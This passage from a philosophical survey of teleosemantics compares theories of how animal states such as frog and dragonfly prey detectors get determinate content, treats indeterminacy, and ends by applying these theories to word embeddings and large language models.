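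1. Start with a "seed", a set of detectable and useful properties whose occurring together helped the detector to spread.
2. Find the mechanism that keeps the properties in the seed together.
3. Add every other property that this mechanism keeps together with them.

The third step is needed because members of a natural kind share many properties, not just two. It should also make the choice of seed unimportant. Whether we start from "orange and nutritious" or "round and not poisoned", the mechanism is peach reproduction, and the final cluster is the kind *peach*.

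But more than one mechanism may keep the seed together. If the Gaia hypothesis were true and the whole earth were a single self-regulating system, that system would keep peaches together with the iron in the planet's core. The iron would then be part of what Democritus represents. Martínez avoids this by choosing the mechanism with the smallest cluster, one that lies within the cluster of every other candidate mechanism. He grants that in some cases no mechanism might meet this condition.

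According to this theory, Democritus's state means "peach". It is false when someone shows him a cardboard orange but true when they show him a poisoned peach, which still came from a peach tree. For a frog that ate only flies, the same procedure would give the content "fly".

### Artiga's dragonflies

Artiga thinks Martínez was right to look at relations among the candidates, but has two objections to his theory. The first concerns the pattern of light on the animal's retina, which also indicated prey and helped the detector to spread. If we include it in the seed, we need a mechanism that keeps retinal patterns together with nutrition, and that mechanism must include the animal's own eye. The resulting cluster would not be a kind of prey, and there may be no English word for it. Martínez could restrict the seed to properties of the prey, but he would need a reason, and finding one is the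 horizontal problem, which his theory was supposed to solve.

The other objection is that animals seem to represent things that may not be homeostatic property clusters, such as the colour red. Martínez must either say that redness is such a cluster, which is hard to believe, or supply a separate theory for colours.

Artiga's own theory keeps Millikan's consumer, which excludes the light on the retina, and replaces property clusters with relations of explanation.

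1. A producer makes signals for a consumer, and each has the appropriate function.
2. List the properties that we must mention in the least detailed Normal explanation of the consumer's past successes. These properties will tend to occur together.
3. The content is whichever property on the list best explains why the others occur with it. If several properties explain this equally well, the content includes them all.

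One property is a better explanation than another mainly when it explains more of the list. For example, cystic fibrosis can cause both inflamed lungs and infertility in men, so it helps to explain both symptoms, but neither symptom explains the disease.

Artiga's main example is a set of dragonfly cells called target-selective descending neurons. They are silent until a target about 1° to 2° across moves in a certain direction through their receptive field. Their firing steers the dragonfly, which catches its prey about 95% of the time. Artiga first supposes that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes. The list would then include being a mosquito, being small, flying, being nutritious and not being poisoned. Being a mosquito explains the flying, because mosquitoes develop wings, as well as the size and the nutrients. Being small explains none of the others. "Bug" explains less than "mosquito" because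 many bugs never grow wings. So the cells' firing means that a mosquito is there.

Artiga treats honeybees in the same way. When their nest overheats, they collect water, which cools the nest as it evaporates. Their success depended on what they collected being H₂O, being liquid, evaporating and cooling the nest. Being H₂O explains the other three, so the bees represent water, and biologists do describe them as foraging for water.

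It is less clear that "mosquito" belongs on the dragonfly's list at all. It does if the consumer's function is to catch mosquitoes, as Artiga assumes. But if the function is to feed the dragonfly, the *least detailed* explanation of its success need not mention mosquitoes.

An example in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) makes this problem harder to avoid. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water, almost all of them inside pitcher plants of the genus *Nepenthes*. The frog finds the pools by the sight, smell and usual location of the plants. Pitcher-plant reproduction keeps these signs occurring together with water, so on Martínez's theory the frog represents pitcher plants. But the frog spawns successfully because it has found water. A pool in a hollow log would do just as well, and a dry pitcher plant would be useless. Shea concludes that the frog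 represents water.

Shea directs the example at Artiga's theory too. Artiga could answer that the plant is not on the list, since the spawn only needed the water. But by the same standard, "mosquito" would not be on the dragonfly's list, since the dragonfly only needed the food. A looser standard would restore "mosquito" but might also add "pitcher plant".

Colours are also a harder case for Artiga's theory than he suggests. He says that the theory can easily allow an animal to represent redness, because redness may be the only property on the list. But redness would not be on the list for a bird that uses red to find ripe berries. The bird needs ripeness, and redness helps only by producing the signal, as light on the retina does. The theory would give the content "red" to a bird that collected red objects because females liked them, since that bird needs the colour itself, but most uses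 of colour vision are more like finding berries.

Artiga also gives reasons for treating the most explanatory property as the content. He argues that ascribing a content gives a compact explanation of why the representation exists, a principle that Martínez also defends. He adds that if a toad snaps at a pellet because it falsely represents a fly, the content explains its behaviour. But "food" would explain the snap equally well, so this doesn't favour "fly". Finally, he argues that the theory's results mostly agree with science and common sense. They do for bees collecting water, but for frogs and toads, scientists' descriptions vary.

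### Shea's 2007 requirement of information

In *Consumers need information* (2007), Shea started from a worry about explanation that Peter Godfrey-Smith had raised in 1996. If someone wants a beer, goes to the fridge and finds one, we can explain their success by their true belief about where the beer was. But on a theory like Millikan's, a signal's content is the condition under which acting on it used to succeed. Saying that an animal succeeded because its signal was true is then close to saying that it succeeded because the conditions for success held. Shea compared this with the joke in Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire* that a drug puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

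His remedy was to add a requirement about information. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, sets out the resulting theory, which Shea called infotel-semantics. For signals of type R to mean C, C must be the condition that made the consumer's response successful, as before. In addition, Rs must carry information about C, and their having done so must help to explain why the signalling system exists. R carries information about C if, within some region and for a common natural reason,

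chance(C | R occurs) > chance(C | R does not occur).

Artiga doubts that information this weak can explain success, and gives fireflies as an example. Male *Photinus* fireflies fly toward the flashes of females, but predatory *Photuris versicolor* fireflies imitate those flashes and eat the males that come. When a male sees a flash, his brain state raises the probability that a mate is there and also that a predator is, so it carries information about both. The predator is not part of the state's content, because approaching one never did a male any good. But if the same information is present whether the male mates or gets eaten, it cannot explain why he succeeds on a particular night. Artiga is right about the particular night, but the information could still explain why males benefit on average from approaching flashes, provided that most flashes come from females.

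A harder problem for the 2007 theory comes from new signals. A honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of nectar, and a bee may perform a dance that no bee has performed before. If there is no nectar at the indicated place, that type of dance has never been correlated with nectar there. On the 2007 theory it would have no content, although it seems to be false. Millikan can say that selection favoured a rule that pairs a whole range of dances with a range of places. Shea's 2018 book similarly allows a whole range of signals to carry information about a range of conditions. For example, a person who has learned from a few trees that the number of rings equals the tree's age can apply the rule to a tree with 42 rings, even if they have never seen one.

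Artiga also argues that Shea's original worry is mistaken, because Millikan defines content by past successes, whereas we want to explain a present one. An elephant's tusks are an adaptation, but they may now do more harm than good because hunters kill elephants for ivory. Likewise, a true signal may no longer lead to success if the world has changed. This seems a good reply to the charge of circularity. If it is, Shea needs a different reason for making information part of content.

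### Correlations that explain success directly

Shea's 2018 theory supplies one, starting from what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, from different starting points and in varying conditions, and if producing it has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by helping the organism to survive. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. An internal state represents the condition whose correlation with the state plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system achieves its task functions.

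Shea illustrates this with a toy that moves along a workbench until it reaches a charger. One of the toy's internal states varies with its position. If a lamp at one end lights the bench, the state also varies with the brightness of the light. The correlation with brightness can explain how the toy reaches the charger only if we add that brightness depends on position. The correlation with position needs no such addition, so its role in the explanation is unmediated and the state represents position.

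The frog's state correlates with patterns on the retina, with small dark things and with flies. The first two correlations explain how the frog catches flies only if we add that these patterns or things usually go with flies. The third explains it directly. Shea can therefore exclude the retinal pattern and the small dark thing in one step, without separate solutions to the horizontal and vertical problems. He also rejects "object worth eating", because frogs have other mechanisms for catching other kinds of food, and giving the states of all these mechanisms the same content would hide what each one does. That leaves "fly" and "flying nutritious object". Shea thinks they explain the frog's success equally well and that there is no basis for choosing between them, which he finds unobjectionable in so simple a system.

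The frog's state can represent flies even if the frog can't tell flies from pellets, and even if flies don't cause the state. If the frog responded to patches of light on the ground where prey usually landed a moment later, its state would still represent the prey. For the same reason, Shea accepts that the kimu would represent the direction that is free of snorf, as long as they are as simple as the systems he discusses.

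Colours are less of a problem for Shea's theory than for Martínez's or Artiga's. If one part of a visual system responds to colour, another to shape, and a third combines them to identify an object, we explain the system's success best by giving the three parts different contents. So "red" can be the content of an early stage even if the animal benefits only from ripe fruit. Shea says that the toad's prey-catching mechanism, at least as philosophers simplify it, has no such stages. A real toad's mechanism may have them, since its T5(2) cells seem to combine signals from other cells. If so, his theory might assign visible features to the earlier cells and prey to the T5(2) cells.

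Shea also offers a fallible test, on which the correlation that matters is the one whose strengthening would most improve the system's performance. Suppose a frog's detector fires 100 times, at 90 specks and 10 passing shadows, and 72 of the specks are flies. The frog would have 80 chances to catch a fly if all 100 firings were at specks, with the same proportion of flies, and 100 chances if all were at flies. If the task is to catch flies, the test therefore favours "fly" over "speck". But if the task is to get fed, and some flies are poisoned, a detector that fired only at wholesome flies would do better still.

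Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects to this dependence on how we describe the task. She grants that all the correlations are objective, but says the frog exploits its state's correlation with small dark things just as much as its correlation with flying food. In her view, the correlation with food looks more direct only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients and prefer simple explanations. One can add that the order reverses if we start from the eye. The state correlates with flies because it responds to small dark things and most of these are flies, so here the correlation with flies is the one that depends on a further correlation.

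Shea says that explanatory relations are objective, and that if they were not, every other science would have the same problem. This reasonably answers someone who doubts explanation in general, but Egan's doubt is about preferring one objective correlation to another. Shea's better defence is that the task does not depend on the theorist. Selection favoured snapping because what the frog caught was nutritious, not because it was small and black. If there is one correct description of the task, there can be a fact about which correlation directly explains it. Neander's example of an antelope whose altered haemoglobin had a series of useful effects suggests that there may be no single correct description.

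Egan also thinks that Shea's explanations would work without content. On her view, the correlations and the history of selection explain why the frog succeeds, and saying that its state *represents* flies is a convenient "gloss" on these facts. Shea had considered this objection in the book and thought it left only a dispute about the word "representation". In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez distinguishes the challenge of saying why a state has its content from that of saying what calling it a representation helps to explain. Any such theory faces both challenges, and Egan's criticism covers both. Shea (2019) replied to Egan and two other reviewers in *Mind & Language*.

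### A predator that eats many species

Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. This is awkward for all three theories, because the useful things no longer belong to one obvious kind. Suppose 100 past catches consisted of 50 mosquitoes, 30 aphids and 20 leafhoppers.

Martínez looks for a mechanism that explains a "sufficient number" of the cases in which detectable and useful properties occurred together. Mosquito reproduction explains half of them. If half is sufficient, the signal means "mosquito" and is false whenever the dragonfly catches an aphid. If not, we need a broader mechanism, perhaps the common ancestry of insects, and the content would be "insect". The theory does not specify how many cases are sufficient.

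Artiga considers this case and accepts the content "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on for the rest of the diet. He adds that "bug" would be a fair approximation if the list were long. But the list would not include an edible species of midge that no dragonfly had eaten before, so a signal produced in response to one would be false even though the midge was as good a meal as any other.

Shea discusses a frog that evolved eating just three species of fly. He thinks a list of the species is a poor explanation, and that a broader category explains both the frog's success and the correlation with its signal. For the dragonfly, the same reasoning would leave "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object" as candidates.

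| Target | "Insect" | "Mosquito, aphid or leafhopper" | "Flying insect" or "flying nutritious object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winged aphid | correct | correct | correct |
| Edible midge of a new species | correct | wrong | correct |
| Poisoned mosquito | correct | correct | not settled |
| Plastic bead | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Shea's theory gives the most plausible result for the midge, without a threshold or a list. But it leaves open whether a dragonfly that chases the poisoned mosquito has made a mistake. The poisoned mosquito is a version of the poisoned fly that separated "fly" from "frog food" in the original example. In 2024, Bergman still counted indeterminacy as a problem for teleosemantics.

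## Accepting that some contents are indeterminate, from 1987

Shea's theory leaves open whether a dragonfly makes a mistake when it chases a poisoned mosquito, and he does not count this against the theory. Other philosophers accept much more indeterminacy. They agree that no further fact about the frog determines whether its state means "fly" or "food", but they draw different conclusions. The state might have several contents at once, a content that depends on who is describing the frog and why, or no content of the kind that a sentence has.

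### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett noticed the problem by 1969, using a dog rather than a frog as his example. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he discussed it using a drinks machine built to accept US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q, that releases the drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also produces Q, and we say it has fooled the machine. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa is physically almost identical to a US quarter. If the new owner chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q now means that a quarter-balboa is there, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

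Suppose the machine accepts a quarter-balboa before anyone has chosen it to accept those coins. Dennett saw no deeper fact about the machine that would settle whether this was a mistake. He thought the same about organisms, because natural selection provides no list of what each part is really for. We work out a part's function by asking what it would be good for, and we work out contents from functions. If two answers make equally good sense of the organism, there is no further fact about which is right.

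In the earlier example, the frog made 0, 30 or 35 mistakes in 100 snaps, depending on whether its state means "small dark moving thing", "fly" or "food". On Dennett's view, an observer can defend any of these counts as long as the description behind it makes good sense of the frog.

But interpretation needs an interpreter whose thoughts must already have content. Dennett accepted that human thoughts are in the same position as Q, since natural selection built us too. His position is consistent, but it will not satisfy anyone who wanted to explain content without mentioning interpretation.

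### Papineau's line at beliefs and desires

In 1998, Papineau made a narrower concession. He thought that animals without separate beliefs and desires are too simple to have states with definite contents. According to Bergman, Papineau's reason was that only the way beliefs and desires work together can settle what each is about.

The frog's signal only starts a snap, but a person's belief that there is a fly on the table can combine with different desires to lead them to swat the fly, photograph it or catch it for a pet frog. All three plans require a fly, but only the last requires a nourishing one, so the belief is about a fly and not about food.

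It is hard to say which animals have enough structure. Hunger strengthens the response of the toad's T5(2) cells but does not combine with their signal to produce a different action, so the toad probably has too little structure by Papineau's standard. A rat that goes to one remembered corner when hungry and another when thirsty is harder to classify.

Bergman also doubts the theory behind the line. Papineau's account of desires makes a belief's content the condition that ensures the satisfaction of whichever desire it combines with, but few true beliefs ensure that a desire is satisfied. The account also needs desires to have definite contents already, and Schulte argued in 2019 that Papineau had not shown that they do. Bergman prefers to say that a state becomes less indeterminate as the animal uses it in more inferences, so no sharp line is needed.

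### Bergman's set of contents

Bergman himself thinks the frog's state really has several contents. He argues in his 2021 paper that this is acceptable, and in his 2024 paper he works out what it would involve.

In the later paper, Bergman reduces teleosemantics to a core that he thinks many versions share. A state has the content P if P must be true for the state to relate to the world as it did on the past occasions that explain the mechanism's success. In the frog's case, a dark speck cast an image on the frog's retina on those occasions, the frog caught the speck, and the speck was a nourishing insect.

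The presence of a speck and the presence of an insect were both part of this pattern, so the state meets the theory's conditions for meaning "speck" and for meaning "insect". Bergman calls the full set of contents that a theory allows for a state the state's "indeterminacy profile". On his view, the frog that snapped 100 times made no mistakes about specks, 30 about insects and 35 about food, and all three counts are facts about the frog.

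Bergman holds that anyone who mentions only one content has left something out. Donald Davidson said instead, about human thought, that several interpretations are equally good and that each is complete on its own. Dennett's view of the frog is similar to Davidson's.

Bergman's main argument, which he takes from Papineau, starts from the fact that philosophers such as Millikan and Neander disagree about which content a successful theory should assign, as well as how to derive it. Their intuitions conflict, and so do their views of what content is supposed to explain. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that each has identified a real property of the frog's state, and that they are disputing which one to call "the content".

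Philosophers disagree about most things, so their disagreement about what the frog represents is weak evidence that the content is indeterminate. The pattern of the disagreement is better evidence, because nobody thinks the frog represents distant helicopters, and nearly every serious proposal falls between what triggers the snap and what makes it worthwhile. Still, one side could be wrong. Neander prefers visible features because they are part of the explanation of how toads see.

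### A pellet, a fly and a poisoned fly

Bergman proposes two tests for a theory that leaves content indeterminate. The test of theoretical adequacy is whether contents can still do the three jobs mentioned earlier: allowing for error, making behaviour fitting and matching the information a state carries. The test of extensional adequacy is how well the theory accounts for the contents people actually ascribe.

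For the first and hardest job, Bergman treats correctness as resemblance to past successes, which can hold in some respects and not others, and to a greater or lesser degree. We can compare three snaps with those successes in four respects: the image on the retina, the speck, the insect and the nourishment.

- A healthy fly matches the past successes in all four respects.
- A poisoned fly matches them in the first three. The frog's state is right that an insect is there and wrong that food is there.
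- A pellet matches them only in the first two. The state is right about the speck and wrong about the insect and the food.

The state is therefore most correct for the healthy fly and least correct for the pellet. Scoring the three cases four, three and two would be unwise, because the gaps between the scores depend on which respects we count. Counting "animal" as well, for example, would widen the gap between the pellet and the flies. The pellet would still rank below the poisoned fly, because the poisoned fly matches past cases in every respect that the pellet does, and in others too.

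Other cases cannot be ranked. A nourishing scrap of meat dangled in front of the frog is food but not an insect, and the poisoned fly is an insect but not food. Neither is closer overall to the past successes unless we decide how much each property matters, and the history of selection does not seem to determine that.

A more general objection is that being correct is being true, and truth does not come in degrees. Bergman replies that perhaps only language-like representations can be true, and that philosophers usually take truth to belong to propositions, not to the states that express them. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the proposition that there is a speck is wholly true and the proposition that there is an insect is wholly false. Only the match between the state and its past successes comes in degrees. This answer seems satisfactory for frogs, but it is less so for language, because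 saying "it is true that there is a fly" seems to pick out one thing as true. Bergman admits that he still has to explain this practice.

The other two jobs cause less trouble, because the contents in the set do not contradict each other. In the 100 snaps, a speck was there every time and an insect only 70 times, so the state is a better guide to specks. But shooting out a tongue makes more sense if an insect is there. Bergman suggests measuring how well each content does each job, building on Martínez's formal work. These measures would also help with the second test by explaining why a theorist interested in vision chooses "speck" while one interested in survival chooses "insect".

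The second test also exposes a problem, because the set includes the image on the retina, which almost nobody thinks the frog represents. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this content or add a condition that excludes it.

### Grue-like contents

An indeterminate theory needs its set of contents to be limited. Bergman considers a pattern, modelled on the artificial property "grue", that threatens this. With 2040 as the chosen date, a snap fits the pattern in either of two ways:

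1. It happens before 2040, and the frog catches and digests an insect.
2. It happens after 2040, and the frog catches a harmless pellet, which prompts a kindly researcher to feed it.

Every successful snap so far fits the pattern, since all of them happened before 2040. A snap at a pellet in 2041 could therefore resemble past successes by fitting it too, and the state would be correct in that respect. We could invent similar patterns for anything else that sets off a snap.

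This is a bigger problem for Bergman than for a theorist who selects one content, because he accepts every content that meets his conditions. If grue-like contents met them, every snap would be correct in some respect, and that kind of correctness would mean very little. He answers that only natural resemblances count, and that many other parts of philosophy also need to distinguish natural resemblances from unnatural ones. Sterelny said much the same about "fly or pellet". The answer is reasonable, but it means even a tolerant theory has to reject some candidates on principle.

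Martínez raised a related problem about specks that move too fast for any frog to catch. Past successes cannot show what the state means when such a speck sets it off, because none of them involved one. Two rules could match for every catchable speck but differ for the fast ones. Here too, Bergman would need to say that one way of extending the rule is more natural than another.

### Why he gave up the comparison with vagueness

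In 2021 Bergman defended indeterminacy by comparing it with vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, yet "bald" is a useful word. Its indeterminacy is limited, since it never applies to a man with a full head of hair. Bergman contrasted this with a problem that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein, in which a speaker's past use of a word places no limit on its future use, which would destroy meaning. The frog's representation seemed more like "bald", because its possible contents form a limited range, from visible features to benefits. A talking frog could still act on a sentence that was indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there".

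By 2024 Bergman had concluded that the two were probably different phenomena. Suppose "my mother is tall" has a set of contents: that she is at least 179.9 cm tall, at least 180.0 cm, at least 180.1 cm, and so on. The set must stop somewhere, which gives "tall" a sharp boundary. Saying that it is indeterminate which set the sentence has does not avoid this, because if the sentence meets the conditions for having the contents P and Q, and also those for having Q and R, then it has a single set containing P, Q and R.

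Millikan's account of vagueness suggests another difference between vague words and the frog's state. On her view, people succeed in using "tall" when someone's height is close enough to a clear case to be useful. "Close enough" has no exact cutoff, so it is unclear whether "tall" meets the condition for meaning "at least 180 cm". But the frog's state clearly meets both the condition for meaning "speck" and the condition for meaning "insect". Vague words are therefore no longer evidence that the frog's kind of indeterminacy exists, and the case for it depends on the disagreement among philosophers and on the two tests.

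### Egan's explanatory gloss

Egan thinks scientists can choose a content for the frog's state because content is not part of the underlying explanation. She developed the view in *How to think about mental content* (Egan 2013), which separates mathematical content from cognitive content. For example, one mechanism in early vision takes in light intensities at points in an image and computes how quickly the intensity changes. Those quantities are its mathematical contents. Scientists who say that its output represents an *edge* are ascribing cognitive content, which Egan calls a "gloss". The gloss is a convenient way of saying that in our surroundings, sharp changes in intensity usually come from the edges of objects.

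Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises the book in which she extended this view in 2025. In the discussion below the precis, she returns to the frog and says that a theorist may take its state to mean "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its surroundings, "food" when explaining its survival, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how the prey-catching mechanism works. How many of the 100 snaps are mistakes then depends on what we want to explain. Bergman agrees that the choice of one content is practical, but he thinks the whole set of contents belongs to the frog whatever anyone wants to explain.

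Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, objects that not all of the explanatory aims require contents. An ecologist who describes worms as the toad's prey needs the concept of prey, but the toad does not. Only the scientist explaining how the toad recognises things has to say what it represents. She adds that if two methods proved equally explanatory in the long run and required different contents, we could conclude that the toad's state really has both. That would bring Egan's view close to Bergman's.

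The most serious objection to Egan's view is that explanatory aims are themselves mental states with content. If the theorist's aims make "fly" the appropriate description, something must explain what those aims are about. Egan could once answer that she was describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not giving a theory of people's thoughts. That answer is harder to give now, because in her 2025 book she holds that ascribing content to mental states *always* serves some practical purpose, even in everyday talk about beliefs. She can still reply, as she did to a reader who raised a similar worry, that content describes what a theory is meant to explain without being part of the explanation. That keeps the scientific explanation from depending on content, but it doesn't explain what the scientist's own aims are about.

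In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Facchin argues that the mathematical contents are indeterminate too. Suppose a device adds two numbers from 1 to 9. If we number the US presidents in order, the same physical states can stand for presidents, so the device that computes 7 + 9 = 16 also takes Jackson and Harrison and gives Lincoln. Egan can reply that there is little point in asking whether the states *really* represent numbers, since the description only has to capture how the device works.

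A device's physical behavior does not always settle which function it computes. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if it stands for 0. In *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, Shagrir says that Egan has yet to explain how she would handle cases where the computation is indeterminate. He notes that Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appealed in 2025 to facts about the environment to settle them. If Egan did the same, some of the facts she now assigns to the gloss might have to enter the computational theory.

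Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. On this view, the physical states that carry content are real, but their contents are a gloss. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". One difficulty, which Facchin raises, is that theorists usually sort representations into types by their contents, whereas Egan has to sort them in some other way first.

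### Rosenberg's stronger conclusion

Rosenberg at first drew a limited conclusion from Fodor's argument. He agreed that selection cannot give the frog's state the content of a sentence, which ascribes one definite property to one definite thing. Since he thought that only selection could give a brain state content, he inferred that neither frogs' nor people's brain states have that kind of content. On this view, human thought is less definite than the language we use to report it.

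Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, goes further and denies that there are beliefs or desires. His evidence comes from place cells in the rat hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a particular location. Scientists can tell from these cells where the rat is and where it is about to go. According to Rosenberg, the order and strength of the firing explain everything the cells do. He finds nothing in them that is *about* a place, and he expects the same of human brains because they are built similarly.

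This does not follow from the physiology alone. Dretske's fuel gauge also works by purely physical means, and its reading can still be wrong. Teleosemanticists think content consists in causal and historical facts, so they expect to find only causes inside the brain. Shea uses place cells as an example of representation. As Egan describes his account, cells that fire together correspond to places that are close together, and the rat uses this correspondence to work out routes. Rosenberg denies that the cells map the space because they have no physical likeness to it, but Shea's correspondence does not require any likeness of that kind.

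Eliminativism also faces the familiar charge that it refutes itself, since the claim that nothing has content appears to have content. Rosenberg devotes part of the paper to answering this charge. His earlier position is less exposed to it, because thoughts can be less definite than sentences and still be about something.

### Whether the indeterminacy spreads to human thought

Artiga thinks that if we accept indeterminate content in simple cases, we will also have to accept it for many states that cognitive science treats as having definite content. Edge detection shows how this could happen. A sharp-bordered shadow on a smooth wall can trigger the state that vision scientists say represents an edge. That state is correct if it means "sharp change in brightness" and wrong if it means "edge of an object".

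Bergman answers, borrowing from Egan, that scientists who ascribe one definite content are using it as shorthand for the whole set, so they need not be mistaken. This makes the spread less alarming, but it also weakens his positive case, because where scientists agree on "edge", there is no disagreement for indeterminacy to explain.

Indeterminacy is harder to accept for beliefs, because most philosophers think that a belief has one content and that we know what it is. In 2021 Bergman argued that beliefs can be determinate even if simpler states are not. He thinks inference narrows the content of a belief, much as the crossing words in a crossword rule out all but one answer to a clue.

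1. Many different signs can lead someone to the same belief, and learning adds new ones. No single sign is always present, so the belief does not represent any of them.
2. The belief can lead to many different actions. No single action's requirements are always relevant, so the belief does not represent those either.
3. What remains is the condition that all these uses need.

Bergman illustrates the first step with a frog that learns to ignore specks that follow the pop of an air gun. If the frog's state meant "speck", it would now fail to produce a true state when one of these specks appeared, so learning to feed itself better would have made it worse at representing. It seems more sensible to say that the state meant "fly" or "edible thing" all along. Schulte pointed out to him that the state's content might instead change as the frog learns. The step also depends on Dretske's appeal to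 learning, which excludes nearer causes but not lookalikes, such as shrews for a person who cannot tell them from mice.

The second step is more persuasive because it separates "fly" from "food" by pointing to uses for which only one of them matters. It does not help with alternatives that are present in every use. W. V. Quine's example was a rabbit and its undetached parts, which are always present together. In the discussion of Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan says that none of the available naturalistic theories can exclude such alternatives. Dan Ryder replies there that the most natural explanation of why a system evolved to track objects mentions whole objects, just as protons, and not their undetached parts, attract electrons. Like Bergman's answer to the grue-like contents, this reply relies on a distinction between natural and unnatural properties that teleosemantics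 does not supply.

Martínez doubts that the theory can explain the content of beliefs about remote matters, such as a belief that there was food inside the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption. Nobody could act successfully on that belief, so its content cannot come from successful uses, yet its content seems perfectly clear. Bergman acknowledged in 2024 that he had overlooked this argument. He is optimistic that the teleosemantic rules for ordinary beliefs can extend to remote ones, but he left defending that view for later work.

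## Teleosemantics applied to trained neural networks, from 2018

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. For most of its training it only predicts words, so it has little chance to act on most of what its text is about. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) asks whether the inner states of such models represent things like grapefruits and governments or only words and syntax. Shea's 2018 theory, on which learning from feedback can supply functions, gave teleosemanticists one way to approach this question.

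### Training as selection

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. When a language model receives text, split into words and parts of words called tokens, activity passes through the layers to produce a probability for every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly the model did, and is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 0.11 if p was 0.9. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) count this as a kind of selection, because arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to persist. They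 take an arrangement's function to be its role in reducing the loss.

Unlike mutations, the adjustments made during training are not random. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, since evolution and training both provide a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of a goal. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues against relying on etiological functions. Even if training does give networks such functions, it is not obvious which contents they determine.

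### What a word vector is for

We can find a producer and a consumer by dividing a network at any layer. The layers before the division produce a pattern of activity. The layers after it turn this pattern into an output, and succeed when the output has a low loss. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) stress the importance of these downstream consumers, because correlation alone does not solve Fodor's disjunction problem.

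Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory like Millikan's to a much simpler system than a modern language model. The abstract of a talk by Mallory at Umeå University identifies the system as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013. Word2Vec gives each word an embedding, a list of numbers also known as a vector. In one version, the program moves through a text and uses each word's vector to predict the words on either side of it. Every word also has another vector for its role as a neighbour, and the program calculates

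P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_x · v_w)

Here v_w is the vector of the word w, u_c is the neighbour vector of the word c, and the sum runs over every word x in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three possible neighbours of "kettle", and that the products u · v are 2 for "boil", 1 for "tea" and −1 for "senate". The program then gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. If these probabilities are far from the proportions in the text, training changes the vectors.

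Millikan's method gives the content of the vector for "kettle" as follows.

1. The consumer is the part of the program that turns the vector into probabilities. Its function is to predict the neighbours of "kettle".
2. With this vector, it succeeds if "boil" makes up about 71% of those neighbours, "tea" 26% and "senate" 4%.
3. Once the vector is there, the consumer needs nothing from actual kettles. If novelists had invented kettles and written exactly the same text, the predictions would have been just as good.
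4. So the vector means that these words appear near "kettle" in roughly these proportions.

Mallory therefore concludes that the descriptive contents of word embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Embeddings also have directive content, because Mallory regards them as what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe and direct. A beaver's splash, for instance, means both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive. A word vector would similarly direct its consumer to assign certain probabilities.

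Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transforming one embedding into another corresponds to transforming its content. In a well-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". On Mallory's account, the step from "man" to "woman" should correspond to a difference between contexts, such as having "she" nearby and not "he", rather than a difference between people.

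This result is convincing for Word2Vec, because during training its vectors only predict neighbouring words. One could reply that engineers wanted vectors that capture what words mean, and that this intention gives the vectors a further function. Mallory's talk addresses the debate over whether intentions determine the functions of artefacts. If they do, the vectors may have richer contents, but those contents would come from the designers' intentions, as a thermometer's purpose does.

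### Text, belief and world

Large language models are usually pretrained to predict the next token in a vast collection of text, then fine-tuned to be more useful or better behaved. Three candidates for the content of their states recur: statistics about which words occur together, what people believe, and how the world is.

Suppose a state in a model makes the model complete a sentence about a mountain's height with "3,100 metres". The state's content could be that texts usually give this figure, that people believe it, or that the mountain is 3,100 metres high.

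| Situation | Texts usually give this figure | People believe it | The mountain is this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate figure in general use | correct | correct | correct |
| A much-copied misprint that nobody believes | correct | wrong | wrong |
| A faulty survey that everyone trusts | correct | correct | wrong |
| A recent correction that few texts include | wrong | correct | correct |

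*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) emphasises that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply text and ratings, and that these people can easily distort those truths. The paper takes this as evidence that the models are "anti-representationalist", but a teleosemanticist could also take it as a reason to think that they represent what people believe about the world rather than the world itself.

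### Two routes to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some states of language models are about the world. The final version (2026) states two conditions drawn from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

They argue that text can satisfy the condition about information because people write it in response to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A language model is one more link in this kind of chain of communication.

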